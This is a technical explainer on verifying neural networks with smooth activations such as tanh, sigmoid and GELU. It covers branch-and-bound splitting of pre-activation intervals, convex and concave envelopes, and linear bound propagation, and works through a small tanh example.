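# Verifying neural networks with smooth activations by splitting pre-activation intervals

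## The verification problem, and why smooth activations never become exact

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region. Testing can find bad inputs, but passing any number of tests doesn't rule out a failure on another input, and bad inputs can be very close to good ones. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, describe adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input that are too small for a person to see but make a network give the wrong output.

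The first verifiers dealt almost entirely with networks that use ReLU, a function whose graph is two straight lines meeting at a corner. Many networks instead use smooth activations, such as the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the GELU. A verifier can still prove properties of these networks by splitting the curves into shorter and shorter pieces, but no piece is ever exactly straight, which causes most of the method's difficulties.

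### Networks and pre-activations

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers in which the output of one layer is the input to the next. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f; the layer maps an input vector x to f(Ax + b). Each neuron therefore computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds its bias to get its pre-activation, z, and applies f to z.

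z is linear in the outputs of the previous layer, so f is the only nonlinear part of the network and the only part that makes verification hard. Bollig notes that if every activation is the identity function, checking whether any input in a box produces a forbidden output reduces to linear programming (optimizing a linear function under linear inequalities), which can be solved in polynomial time.

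The value of z depends on the input, and a verifier must account for all inputs in the region at once. It does this with a pre-activation interval [l, u] that provably contains z for every allowed input. In the first layer, the verifier computes the interval by simple arithmetic on the input ranges. In later layers, it derives the interval from bounds on earlier neurons, and the result is usually wider than the range z actually takes.

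### Three smooth curves

ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is flat to the left of 0 and rises with slope 1 to the right.

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is S-shaped. It is close to 0 for very negative z, rises through 1/2 at z = 0, where its slope is 1/4, and levels off just below 1. The curve bends upward (is convex) left of 0 and downward (is concave) right of 0, so its inflection point is at z = 0. Tanh, (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)), has the same shape on a different scale. It runs from −1 to 1, and its inflection point is at the origin, where its slope is 1.

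Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed the activation z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Transformer models such as BERT and the Vision Transformer use it. Its graph resembles ReLU with a rounded corner, but it dips below zero on the left, reaches a minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75, and then climbs towards the line y = z. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) derives GELU's second derivative as φ(z)(2 − z²), where φ is the standard normal density. Since φ is always positive, GELU is convex between its inflection points at ±√2 (about ±1.414) and concave outside them. A verifier that can enclose S-shaped curves therefore still needs extra cases for GELU, which has two inflection points and is not monotonic.

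### What there is to prove

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, use a formulation that most of the field shares. They apply a function to the network's output that measures how well the requirement holds, and call the combination h. The specification is then that h(x) > 0 for every x in the input region. The number h(x), called the specification margin at x, is positive exactly when the requirement holds there, and its size shows by how much.

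The usual case is robustness of an image classifier. The network gives each class a score, and h(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. The region is a small box around one image, in which every pixel value may move up or down by at most ε. Shi and colleagues ran many of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, with ε = 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The box is narrow, but it has 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in the photograph, and even its 2^3072 corners are too many to enumerate.

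Other requirements have the same form. Bollig lists fairness (a loan decision that stays the same when only gender or ethnicity changes) and the equivalence of a large network with a smaller replacement. Some papers state the question in reverse. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, describe the unsafe outputs and ask whether any allowed input leads to them, so "satisfiable" is the bad outcome because it means the network can produce an unsafe output.

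A verifier can report that the specification holds, report that it fails (preferably with a counterexample), or run out of time. It is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved, and complete if it gives a correct yes or no on every instance in finite time. Isac and colleagues use the terms slightly differently, calling an algorithm sound only if neither of its answers is ever wrong, and complete if it always terminates. In practice, a verifier must be sound, because an unsound proof gives no more assurance than a passed test, but it can often run out of time and still be useful.

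### A network small enough to solve by hand

The following example has one input and two tanh neurons:

h(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + 0.35, for x in [−1, 1].

The pre-activations are z1 = 2x and z2 = x, with intervals [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. The output layer subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's and adds a bias of 0.35. The specification is h(x) > 0 on the whole input interval.

It holds, but only narrowly. The margin is about 0.148 at x = −1 and 0.35 at x = 0, and between them h reaches its minimum of about 0.0497 near x = −0.53. With t = tanh(x), the double-angle formula gives tanh(2x) − tanh(x) = t(1 − t²)/(1 + t²). Setting the derivative to zero gives t² = √5 − 2, which confirms the location of the minimum.

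A verifier has no such identity available, so it treats the two neurons as separate curves. The crudest bound combines the worst value of each. Since tanh(z1) is at least −0.964 and tanh(z2) is at most 0.762, h is at least −0.964 − 0.762 + 0.35, or about −1.376. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful. No input brings h close to it, because the first worst case needs x = −1 and the second needs x = 1. To prove the specification, the verifier must find a lower bound less than 0.05 below the true minimum.

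### Branch-and-bound, and why it ends for ReLU

Branch-and-bound is the standard way to close such a gap. The verifier computes a lower bound on h over the whole problem by enclosing each activation curve in a simpler region, typically between two straight lines. If the bound is positive, the specification holds. If it is zero or less, the specification may be false or the enclosure may be too loose, so the verifier splits the problem, bounds each part, discards those with positive bounds and splits the rest again.

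One way to split is to pick a neuron and cut its pre-activation interval [l, u] at a point p, into [l, p] and [p, u]. Every allowed input puts the neuron's pre-activation value z in at least one of the two pieces, so proving the property for both pieces proves it for the whole interval. Splitting helps because straight lines can follow the activation curve more closely over shorter intervals.

A ReLU neuron has one natural split point, at 0. If the interval lies wholly on one side of 0, the neuron is already linear and needs no split. If the interval straddles 0, splitting there gives two linear pieces with no error. The neuron outputs z on the positive side (active) and 0 on the negative side (inactive). If ReLU replaces tanh in the example, h becomes ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) + 0.35. This equals x + 0.35 for x ≥ 0 and 0.35 for x ≤ 0, so the minimum of 0.35 is exact. Two neurons could produce four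 combinations of signs, but z1 and z2 always have the same sign here, so two subproblems cover everything.

The same argument works for a ReLU network of any size. Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every pre-activation, the network is a linear function and the sign conditions are linear inequalities, so a linear program finds the exact minimum. A network with n neurons has at most 2^n sign patterns, so the search must end, and it ends with the right answer. Branch-and-bound can therefore be complete for ReLU networks.

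Checking a finite number of patterns can still take too long. A network with six layers of 100 neurons has up to 2^600 patterns, a 181-digit number, and verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Bollig shows why with a small gadget. If r1, r2 and r3 are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Such gadgets evaluate the clauses of a logical formula, so a verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks could also quickly solve a notoriously hard kind of logic puzzle. Good bounds matter in practice because they let the verifier discard most of the patterns in bulk.

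### Why the smooth case is different

No cut can make a smooth activation linear on each piece, as the cut at 0 does for ReLU. A function is linear on an interval only if its second derivative is zero throughout the interval. The second derivatives of sigmoid and tanh are zero only at 0, and that of GELU only at ±√2. Any interval of positive width therefore contains points where the curve bends, so linear lower and upper bounds must leave a gap between them.

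In the example, after both tanh neurons are split at 0, the minimum of h lies in the half where x is in [−1, 0]. Because h subtracts tanh(z2), a lower bound on h requires an upper bound on tanh(z2). Tanh is convex over [−1, 0], so the lowest straight line that stays above it is the chord between its endpoints. The gap between the chord and the curve is largest near z2 = −0.53, at about 0.082, and this is almost exactly where h is only 0.05 above zero. Even if the first neuron were bounded exactly, the lower bound on h over this half would be about −0.03, so the verifier has to split again.

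Further splits reduce the error quickly. The distance between a curve and its chord is at most M·w²/8, where w is the width of the interval and M is the largest size of the second derivative on it, so halving an interval cuts this limit to a quarter or less. Where tanh bends most, a width of 0.1 leaves a distance of about 0.001, and a width of 0.01 leaves about 0.00001. Not every neuron needs splitting. Over [5, 6], for example, tanh rises by less than 0.0001, so for most purposes a verifier can treat such a neuron as a constant. The error shrinks with every split but never reaches zero, so the search has no finite list of cases to work through, and whether it stops depends on how much margin the specification has.

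Nobody knows whether a cleverer algorithm could settle every instance exactly. Isac and colleagues studied networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, and proved that an algorithm for verifying all such networks exists if and only if Tarski's exponential function problem has a positive answer. The logician Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether an algorithm can decide the truth of every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. He had already shown that an algorithm can do this for statements without the exponential. Isac and colleagues added in 2023 that they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to terminate with a correct answer on networks with smooth activations.

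Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie later proved that Tarski's question has a positive answer if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture, from number theory, limits how many algebraic relations can hold between numbers and their exponentials. It was still unproven in November 2026, when D'Aquino and Eterović derived a further result from it in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026).

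Verification is difficult when a value lies exactly on the borderline. Calculating enough decimal places will eventually show whether a nonzero number is positive or negative, but calculating finitely many cannot prove that a number is exactly zero. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that with a small tolerance around the borderline, the problem becomes NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and GELU, even for networks with at most six neurons per layer.

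### Tools that attack the problem

Dedicated verifiers exploit a network's layered structure to compute bounds very fast. The best known, α,β-CROWN, includes GenBaB, Shi and colleagues' method for splitting neurons with general nonlinear functions. VeriNet and a version of Marabou also split sigmoid neurons, while DeepPoly and PRIMA bound the curves without splitting them. General global-optimization solvers are not specialized for neural networks. They accept h as a formula and search for its minimum by splitting the ranges of continuous variables, which is called spatial branch-and-bound. A third approach fixes the pieces before the search begins. The user replaces each curve with a chain of straight segments, adds integer variables that select a segment, and passes the result to a mixed-integer linear programming solver. That solver can solve the segmented problem exactly, but its answer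 applies to the original network only if the encoding also accounts for the distance between the segments and the curve.

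## Bounding one activation curve on an interval

A verifier that encloses each activation curve more tightly needs fewer splits later. For tanh and sigmoid, simple geometry gives the tightest convex enclosure.

*Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions* (Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber, 2022) defines the convex envelope of f over an interval as the pointwise highest convex function that never exceeds f. The concave envelope is the lowest concave function that never drops below f. The region between them is the smallest convex region that contains the graph.

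### Three cases for an S-shaped curve

Suppose that f is convex to the left of 0 and concave to the right, as tanh and sigmoid are.

If u ≤ 0, f is convex on [l, u], so its convex envelope is f itself. Its concave envelope is the chord, the straight line between (l, f(l)) and (u, f(u)). A convex curve never rises above its chord, so the chord is an upper bound. It is also the lowest concave upper bound, because a concave function that is at least f at both endpoints can't go below the line between them.

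If l ≥ 0, f is concave and the roles swap: the chord lies below and the curve is its own upper envelope.

If l < 0 < u, the chord may cross the curve. The chord of tanh over [−2, 2] has slope 0.482. At z = −1 its height is −0.482, well above tanh(−1) = −0.762, while at z = 1 it is below the curve, so it bounds tanh on neither side. The convex envelope follows the curve from l to some point p ≤ 0, then leaves it along a straight line to the right endpoint. The slopes of curve and line must agree at p:

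f′(p) = (f(u) − f(p))/(u − p).

Only the point of tangency works for p, as two other choices on [−2, 2] show. At p = −1, the curve has slope 0.420 and the line to the right endpoint has slope 0.575, so the line rises above the curve just after p and is not a lower bound. At p = −0.5, the slope would drop from 0.786 on the curve to 0.570 on the line, so the combined function would not be convex.

The tangent point can fall outside the interval. On [−0.5, 2], the tangent from the right endpoint touches the curve at about −0.770, to the left of −0.5. The convex envelope is then the chord, which stays below the curve on this shorter interval. Schweidtmann and Mitsos (2018), in *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded*, handle this case by solving the tangency equation and replacing p by l whenever the solution is less than l.

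The concave envelope mirrors this construction. It follows a straight line from the left endpoint l to a tangent point q ≥ 0, where f′(q) = (f(q) − f(l))/(q − l), and then follows the curve to u. If q would exceed u, the envelope is again the chord.

### Solving the tangency equation

The tangency equation mixes exponentials with ordinary powers of p, so it has no algebraic solution and a program has to approximate p. It helps to multiply out the fraction and define

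G(p) = f(p) + f′(p)(u − p) − f(u).

G(p) is the height of the tangent at p above the curve, measured at u. The derivative of G is f″(p)(u − p), which is positive wherever the curve is strictly convex, so G increases up to the inflection point and crosses zero at most once.

Bisection keeps one point where G is negative and another where it is positive, and repeatedly tests the midpoint. For tanh on [−2, 2] it starts from −2 and 0. G is negative at −1, positive at −0.5, positive at −0.75 and negative at −0.875, so four tests confine p to [−0.875, −0.75]. Twenty halvings leave a range about two millionths wide. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a C++ tool that finds the tangent points of the sigmoid by binary search over a table of precomputed values.

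Newton's method replaces p with p − G(p)/(f″(p)(u − p)) at each step. Starting from −1, it reaches −0.757 after one step and −0.770 after two. Schweidtmann and Mitsos use this method and supply the derivative as a formula.

An approximate p still gives a sound bound if it errs to the left. The tangent to the curve at any p between l and the true tangent point lies below the curve on the convex part, and it is also below the curve at u because G(p) is negative. On the concave part, the curve stays above the chord between 0 and u, and the tangent is below that chord at both ends. The tangent is therefore a valid lower bound on the whole interval. A program can stop bisection at any time and use the tangent at the left end of its current range, subject only to rounding errors in the arithmetic.

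The same argument gives a sound lower line for each tangent point from l up to p. The choice of line matters because the fast verifiers propagate one straight line on each side of the curve, not a curved envelope. When the interval crosses the inflection point, LeCates and Wu take the steepest of these lines, the one through the endpoint.

### Tanh from −2 to 2

In the example network, the first neuron has the pre-activation interval [−2, 2]. The tangent point is p ≈ −0.770, the slope there is about 0.5816, and the lower line is

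0.5816z − 0.1991.

Tanh is symmetric about the origin, so the upper line is 0.5816z + 0.1991, which touches the curve at 0.770. The two lines are parallel and about 0.398 apart vertically. The envelopes coincide with these lines between −0.770 and 0.770. Outside that range, one of the envelopes follows the curve, and the relaxation gap narrows to zero at the endpoints. The largest gap is therefore about 0.398 for both the envelopes and the lines, but the envelopes enclose less area.

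Schweidtmann and Mitsos prove that the envelopes of tanh are once continuously differentiable and strictly increasing. The first property follows mostly from the tangency equation, which makes the slopes match where the curve meets the line. The envelopes are not in general twice differentiable, because the second derivative jumps at that point. On [−2, 2], it falls from about 0.75 to 0 at p. They also prove that the slope of each envelope changes at a limited rate, with a bound that grows with the interval. A sharper bound is about 0.770, the maximum size of the second derivative of tanh. These properties let an optimizer use ordinary gradient methods on a relaxation of the whole network, which many other relaxations do not allow because they have corners.

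The sigmoid needs no separate treatment because it equals (1 + tanh(z/2))/2. Applying the same formula to the envelopes of tanh over [l/2, u/2] gives the sigmoid's envelopes over [l, u]. For example, the sigmoid's largest gap over [−4, 4] is about 0.199, half the largest gap of 0.398 for tanh over [−2, 2].

### How fast the gap closes

After a cut at 0, the curve bends only one way on each half of the interval. On [0, 2], the lower envelope of tanh is the chord and the upper envelope is tanh itself. The gap between them is largest, about 0.283, near z = 0.907, where the curve is parallel to the chord. Cutting [0, 2] at 1 reduces the largest gap to 0.082 on [0, 1] and 0.043 on [1, 2].

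The limit of M·w²/8 on the distance between a curve and its chord follows from Rolle's theorem, by which a smooth function has a point of zero slope between any two of its zeros. Let e(z) be the difference between f and its chord over [l, u]. It is zero at both ends. Pick any z strictly between them, and choose the constant K so that

e(t) − K(t − l)(t − u)

is zero at t = z as well as at l and u. A smooth function with three zeros has at least two points of zero slope, and between those a point where its second derivative is zero. The second derivative here is f″(t) − 2K, so K = f″(t)/2 for some t in the interval. Hence

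|f(z) − chord(z)| ≤ (M/2)(z − l)(u − z) ≤ M·w²/8,

where M is again the largest |f″| on the interval and w its width. The last step holds because the product (z − l)(u − z) peaks at the midpoint, with value w²/4.

For tanh, f″ = −2t(1 − t²) with t = tanh(z). |f″| reaches its maximum of 4/(3√3), about 0.770, at t = 1/√3, or z ≈ 0.658. On [1, 2] the curve bends less, and M is about 0.640.

| Interval | Largest gap for tanh | Limit M·w²/8 |
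|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | 0.283 | 0.385 |
| [0, 1] | 0.082 | 0.096 |
| [1, 2] | 0.043 | 0.080 |

A verifier that uses two straight lines needs a tangent on the curved side, and it can choose which one. The tangent parallel to the chord keeps the gap between the lines constant, at 0.082 on [0, 1]. The tangent at the midpoint leaves the least area between them, because the area under a line over an interval is the width times the line's height at the midpoint, and no upper line can be lower there than the curve. The midpoint tangent is above the curve by at most M(w/2)²/2, which is again M·w²/8, so the total gap between the two lines is at most M·w²/4. With either tangent, the gap shrinks with the square of the width.

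On an interval that contains the inflection point, the gap still shrinks at least as fast as the square of the width. The function f(z) − (M/2)(z − l)(u − z) is convex, because the subtracted term adds M to the second derivative, and it never exceeds f. The convex envelope is at least as high as this function, so it is within M·w²/8 of the curve. Around 0, where tanh is almost straight, the gap shrinks with the cube of the width. It is 0.398 on [−2, 2], 0.109 on [−1, 1] and 0.018 on [−0.5, 0.5]. The gap on [0, 1] is more than four times the gap on [−0.5, 0.5], although the two intervals have the same width, so width alone is a poor guide to how much error a neuron contributes.

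### GELU, case by case

GELU is convex only between its inflection points at ±√2, so an interval can contain up to three stretches, alternately concave and convex. The tangent argument still works on each side, but the straight part may now start from either endpoint or both.

| Interval [l, u] | Convex envelope (below) | Concave envelope (above) |
|---|---|---|
| Within [−√2, √2] | The curve | The chord |
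| Entirely left of −√2 or right of √2 | The chord | The curve |
| Crosses √2 only | The curve, then a tangent line to the right endpoint | The chord if l ≤ 0; otherwise a tangent line from the left endpoint, then the curve |
| Crosses −√2 only | A tangent line from the left endpoint, then the curve | The chord if u ≥ 0; otherwise the curve, then a tangent line to the right endpoint |
| Crosses both | A tangent line, the curve, another tangent line | The chord |

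As with tanh, the chord replaces a tangent line whenever the tangent point would fall outside the interval.

On every interval [l, u] that contains 0, the concave envelope of GELU is the chord between the endpoints. GELU is z·Φ(z), and Φ is increasing. For z between 0 and u, z·Φ(z) is therefore at most z·Φ(u), a straight line from the origin to the right endpoint. For z between l and 0, z is negative and Φ(z) is at least Φ(l), so z·Φ(z) is at most z·Φ(l), a straight line from the left endpoint to the origin. Together these lines form a bent line that lies on or above the curve. Its slope increases from Φ(l) to Φ(u) at the origin, so it lies on or below the chord, and so does the curve. The argument requires only that Φ increases, so it also covers SiLU, which is z times the sigmoid.

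On [−3, 3], the convex envelope of GELU is a line of slope −0.077 from the left endpoint to about −0.976, the curve itself from there to about 0.976, and a line of slope 1.077 to the right endpoint. The upper envelope is the chord, with slope 1/2. The gap between the envelopes is largest at 0, where it is about 1.496, close to the 1.5 for ReLU. Splitting the interval at 0 removes the whole gap for ReLU but leaves a maximum gap of about 0.169 on each side for GELU. Further splits reduce that gap at the quadratic rate, with M at most 0.798.

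### Fixing the slope and shifting the line

Case analysis of this kind takes work for each new activation, and a mistake in one case can make a verifier unsound. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, propose a construction called SLiR that avoids most of it. An upper line has the form mz + b. SLiR fixes the slope m first and then computes the smallest offset that keeps the line above the curve:

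b(m) = max of f(z) − mz over z in [l, u].

Geometrically, this slides a line of slope m upward just until it lies on or above the curve across the interval. The lower line uses the minimum instead of the maximum. Every slope gives a sound line, so a program can later tune m by gradient descent without proving soundness again.

The maximum of f(z) − mz lies either at an endpoint or at a point where f′(z) = m. For tanh, the second condition becomes 1 − tanh²(z) = m, so z = ±artanh(√(1 − m)) for m between 0 and 1. With m = 0.5 on [−2, 2], the candidates are −2, −0.881, 0.881 and 2, where f(z) − mz equals 0.036, −0.266, 0.266 and −0.036. The upper line is therefore 0.5z + 0.266, and the lower line is 0.5z − 0.266. The paper's main text misprints artanh as arctan, though the appendix has the correct function. Anyone who copied the misprint would test z = 0.615 instead of 0.881 and get an offset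 of 0.240, which gives a line that cuts through the curve.

For the sigmoid, z also has a closed form. The sigmoid's slope is s(1 − s), where s is its output, so the condition is the quadratic equation s(1 − s) = m. Its solutions are s = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m), and inverting the sigmoid gives z.

Some sound slopes give needlessly loose bounds. On [−2, 2], an upper line for tanh with m = 0.7 touches the curve at the left endpoint. The line with slope 0.5816 passes through the same point and is lower everywhere else, so the steeper line is never the better choice. Kern and colleagues prove that any slope outside the range of slopes on the upper edge of the graph's convex hull is likewise never the better choice. For tanh on [−2, 2], that range is about 0.071 to 0.582.

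GELU has no closed form for the points where its slope equals m. A numerical search could miss the maximum, and a certified search for every neuron at every tuning step would be too slow. SLiR therefore replaces the curve, once, with two chains of straight segments, one provably above it and the other provably below.

To build the upper chain, SLiR first uses ordinary numerical routines to choose breakpoints on the curve so that each chord is as long as possible while its error stays near a chosen tolerance. These routines provide no guarantee. To guarantee the bound, SLiR computes a certified upper limit on f(z) − γz over each segment, where γ is the segment's slope, and uses that limit as the segment's offset. Neighbouring segments may have different heights where they meet, but the bound remains valid because it only has to hold at each point separately.

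The certified limit comes from Piyavskii's method, which needs only a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the function never changes by more than L per unit of z. Between two sample points a distance d apart, the function can't exceed the average of its two sampled values by more than L·d/2. The method adds a sample where this limit is highest, which lowers the limit there. It repeats this until the limit is close to the function. If it stops early, the limit is looser but still valid. GELU's slope is never larger than about 1.129, so L = 1.129 works everywhere.

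Kern and colleagues tighten the method in two ways. They allow a smaller L where the activation is flatter. They also apply L to f alone and subtract γz exactly, whereas the standard approach applies the larger constant L + |γ| to the difference f(z) − γz.

Once the chain is built, finding b(m) takes little computation. On each straight segment, f(z) − mz is replaced by a linear function, which has its maximum at one end, so one evaluation per segment is enough. All neurons in a layer can share a single chain. The bound is somewhat looser because the line must lie above the chain and not just the curve, but adding a new activation requires only a Lipschitz constant or a formula for the points where the curve has a given slope. For the activations that SLiR shares with α-CROWN, the bound-propagation method behind α,β-CROWN, Kern and colleagues count 154 lines of code in SLiR and 1,340 in α-CROWN.

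### Exact envelopes for more activations

Wilhelm and colleagues instead derived exact envelopes for a library of activations, grouped by where they are convex. For convex activations, such as ReLU, the exponential linear unit (ELU) and the softplus, the lower envelope is the function itself and the upper envelope is the chord. The library also covers S-shaped activations and adds new envelopes for GELU and SiLU.

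A general-purpose program could instead break an activation into additions, divisions and exponentials, bound each operation and combine the results. Wilhelm and colleagues explain that this gives loose bounds because, when a variable appears more than once in a formula, the program treats each appearance as if it could vary independently. They call this the dependency problem.

Interval arithmetic can give very loose bounds when a formula contains z more than once. For example, tanh(z) can be written as (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1). On [−1, 1], the numerator can be as large as 6.389 and the denominator as small as 1.135, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 5.63, although tanh never exceeds 0.762 on this interval. The bound is loose because it combines the numerator at z = 1 with the denominator at z = −1. The equivalent formula 1 − 2/(e^(2z) + 1) contains z only once, so interval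 arithmetic gives the exact range.

Schweidtmann and Mitsos compared four ways of writing tanh, using convex and concave relaxations instead of plain intervals. The version in which z appears only once was the tightest of the four on [−1, 1], but all four were considerably looser than the envelopes. Getting the range right does not ensure that the bounding curves are tight inside it.

### The envelope of a whole neuron

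Even exact envelopes of the activation lose information, because any two inputs x with the same weighted sum z get the same bounds, wherever they are in the input box. Carrasco and Muñoz (2024), in *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*, compute the envelopes of the whole neuron, σ(w·x + b), as a function of x over a box.

For tanh(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1], the pre-activation interval is [−2, 2]. At the corner (1, −1) the sum is 0, and the envelopes of tanh alone allow any output from −0.199 to 0.199. The whole-neuron envelopes give exactly 0 there, because a corner is not an average of other points in the box, so the function's value is the only constraint on the bounds. The sum is also 0 at the centre (0, 0), but the centre is an average of other points, and the whole-neuron envelopes allow the full range from −0.199 to 0.199. On the edge x₁ = 1 the sum runs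 only from 0 to 2, where tanh is concave, so the whole-neuron upper envelope is the curve itself.

Carrasco and Muñoz turn this into a recursive formula. They first rescale the box to run from 0 to 1 in every direction and flip inputs so that all weights are positive. At the corner where every input is 0, the pre-activation is then at its minimum, b. They find the tangent point q for the full pre-activation interval, exactly as in one dimension. The concave envelope at x then takes one of three forms:

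- Where w·x + b ≥ q, it equals the function.
- Where w·x + b < q, extend the ray from the zero corner through x until it reaches a face of the box on which some input equals 1. If the pre-activation at that point is at least q, the envelope at x is the one-dimensional straight line, evaluated at w·x + b.
- If the pre-activation at that point is still below q, compute the envelope on the face, which has one dimension fewer, and interpolate linearly along the ray between that value and the value at the zero corner.

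The third form is recursive, with one fewer input at each step, so evaluating the envelope at a point requires computing at most n one-dimensional envelopes, where n is the number of inputs. Reflecting the activation gives the convex envelope.

The theorem covers activations whose concave envelope is always a straight line followed by the curve, including all convex and S-shaped ones. It does not cover GELU, whose concave envelope on [−3, −1], for example, follows the curve first and ends with a straight line.

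The extra tightness of whole-neuron envelopes fades in deeper networks. *Deterministic global optimization with trained neural networks* (Witte, Lüthje and colleagues, 2025) compared them with separate envelopes on tanh networks trained to imitate a function of two variables. With one hidden layer, the whole-neuron envelopes were tighter, most of all at the corners of the input box, and matched the separate envelopes at the centre. With three hidden layers, the relative difference was below 1% and appeared only near the boundary. The pre-activation intervals in later layers had become so wide that tanh was saturated over much of them, and both relaxations were almost flat. The difference became visible again on a much smaller input box, [−0.1, 0.1] in each variable, so whole-neuron envelopes can still help once a search has split the problem into small subproblems.

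Separate envelopes keep the pre-activation z as a quantity that the solver can bound. When Witte and colleagues used the relaxations to narrow intervals inside the network, separate envelopes became tighter than whole-neuron envelopes, because the solver could narrow the interval of each pre-activation and then redraw the tanh envelope over the shorter range. A whole-neuron envelope depends only on the ranges of the neuron's inputs, so a shorter interval for z doesn't tighten it.

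## Running the search: propagate, split, propagate again

A verifier bounds the margin h by substituting the pair of lines around each activation curve into the network, layer by layer, until the bound depends only on the input.

### From neuron lines to a bound on the margin

The substitution, called linear bound propagation, starts at the output, where h is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. In each term a·f(z), the verifier replaces f(z) with its lower line if a is positive and with its upper line if a is negative, since a negative weight makes the term smallest when f(z) is largest. These replacements never raise the sum, so the result is a valid lower bound on h.

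Every term is now linear in a pre-activation, and each pre-activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The verifier substitutes these sums, collects one coefficient for each neuron in the previous layer, and applies the same sign rule to those coefficients. A neuron may raise h through one neuron in the next layer and lower it through another. These effects partly cancel because the verifier adds them before applying the sign rule.

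At the input, the result has the form h(x) ≥ A·x + c, where A holds one coefficient per input. The minimum over a box needs no solver, because each input simply goes to whichever end of its range makes its term smaller. For a box with centre x₀ that extends ε in each direction, Shi and colleagues write the minimum as

A·x₀ − ε(|A₁| + … + |A_d|) + c.

For instance, if the bound is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 and both inputs lie in [−0.1, 0.1], its minimum is 1 − 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5.

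In the example network, tanh(z1) has the coefficient +1 and takes its lower line on [−2, 2], which is 0.5816z1 − 0.1991. Tanh(z2) has the coefficient −1 and takes its upper line on [−1, 1]. The tangent construction gives 0.8162z2 + 0.0546 for that line. With z1 = 2x and z2 = x, the bound becomes

h(x) ≥ 1.1631x − 0.1991 − 0.8162x − 0.0546 + 0.35 ≈ 0.347x + 0.096.

Its minimum is at x = −1, so the root bound is about −0.251. Taking the worst value of each neuron separately gave −1.376. Most of the improvement comes from keeping x in the formula, because the two slopes then largely cancel.

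The lines at a neuron depend on its pre-activation interval, which the verifier must compute separately for neurons deep in the network. It treats each such neuron's pre-activation as the network's output and propagates back to the input twice, once for the interval's lower end and once for its upper end. It works layer by layer from the input, because it needs the lines in earlier layers to bound later ones.

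### The loop

GenBaB, the branch-and-bound procedure of Shi and colleagues, begins with one such propagation over the whole problem. Many instances end there. If the root bound is not positive, GenBaB puts the problem in a pool and repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the pool. GenBaB stores each one as a full set of pre-activation intervals.
2. Choose a neuron by an estimate of how much the bound would improve, and look up a split point p in a table computed beforehand.
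3. Make two copies of the subproblem, one for each side of p, and draw new bounding lines for the neuron in each.
4. Propagate again in each copy, with the split added as a constraint.
5. Discard every copy whose bound is positive and return the others to the pool.

The verifier has proved the specification once the pool is empty. If time runs out first, it has no proof, no matter how many pieces it has discarded. Shi and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per instance in their image experiments.

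GenBaB takes subproblems from the pool in batches because propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many subproblems in parallel. It adjusts the batch size to the available memory.

The procedure splits a value rather than a particular activation function. In networks such as the LSTM, a recurrent network, the same internal value feeds both a tanh and a multiplication, so one split of that value tightens the enclosures of both operations.

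### Three splits for the example

The search below always splits z1. On a piece where tanh bends only one way, it bounds tanh with the chord on one side and the tangent parallel to the chord on the other. After every split, it updates the range of x and the interval of z2. This is easy here because z1 = 2x and z2 = x. For example, if z1 is in [−2, −1], then x and z2 are both in [−1, −0.5].

| Interval of z1 | Range of x | Linear lower bound on h | Its minimum |
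|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | [−1, 1] | 0.347x + 0.096 | −0.251 |
| [0, 2] | [0, 1] | 0.202x + 0.268 | +0.268 |
| [−2, 0] | [−1, 0] | 0.202x + 0.067 | −0.135 |
| [−2, −1] | [−1, −0.5] | −0.194x − 0.090 | +0.007 |
| [−1, 0] | [−0.5, 0] | 0.599x + 0.268 | −0.031 |
| [−1, −0.5] | [−0.5, −0.25] | 0.329x + 0.192 | +0.027 |
| [−0.5, 0] | [−0.25, 0] | 0.869x + 0.336 | +0.119 |

The first split, at 0, proves the right half immediately but leaves the left half with a bound of −0.135. Tanh is convex on the left half, so the lower line for tanh(z1) is the tangent parallel to its chord. This tangent has slope 0.482 and touches the curve at z1 = −0.907, which gives 0.482z1 − 0.283. The upper line for tanh(z2) is its chord, 0.762z2. Substituting both lines gives the third row of the table.

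Splitting the left half at −1 proves [−2, −1] by a margin of only 0.007. The lower bound on [−1, 0] is still slightly below zero, but a third split, at −0.5, proves both halves. The four final pieces all have positive lower bounds and together cover every input.

At each stage, the lowest bound among the current pieces is a valid lower bound for the whole problem. It rises from −0.251 to −0.135, then to −0.031 and finally to 0.007. This last bound is positive, so it proves the specification, even though it is still well below the true minimum of h, about 0.0497. If the bias were 0.30 instead of 0.35, the minimum would be just below zero, and no amount of splitting could prove the specification.

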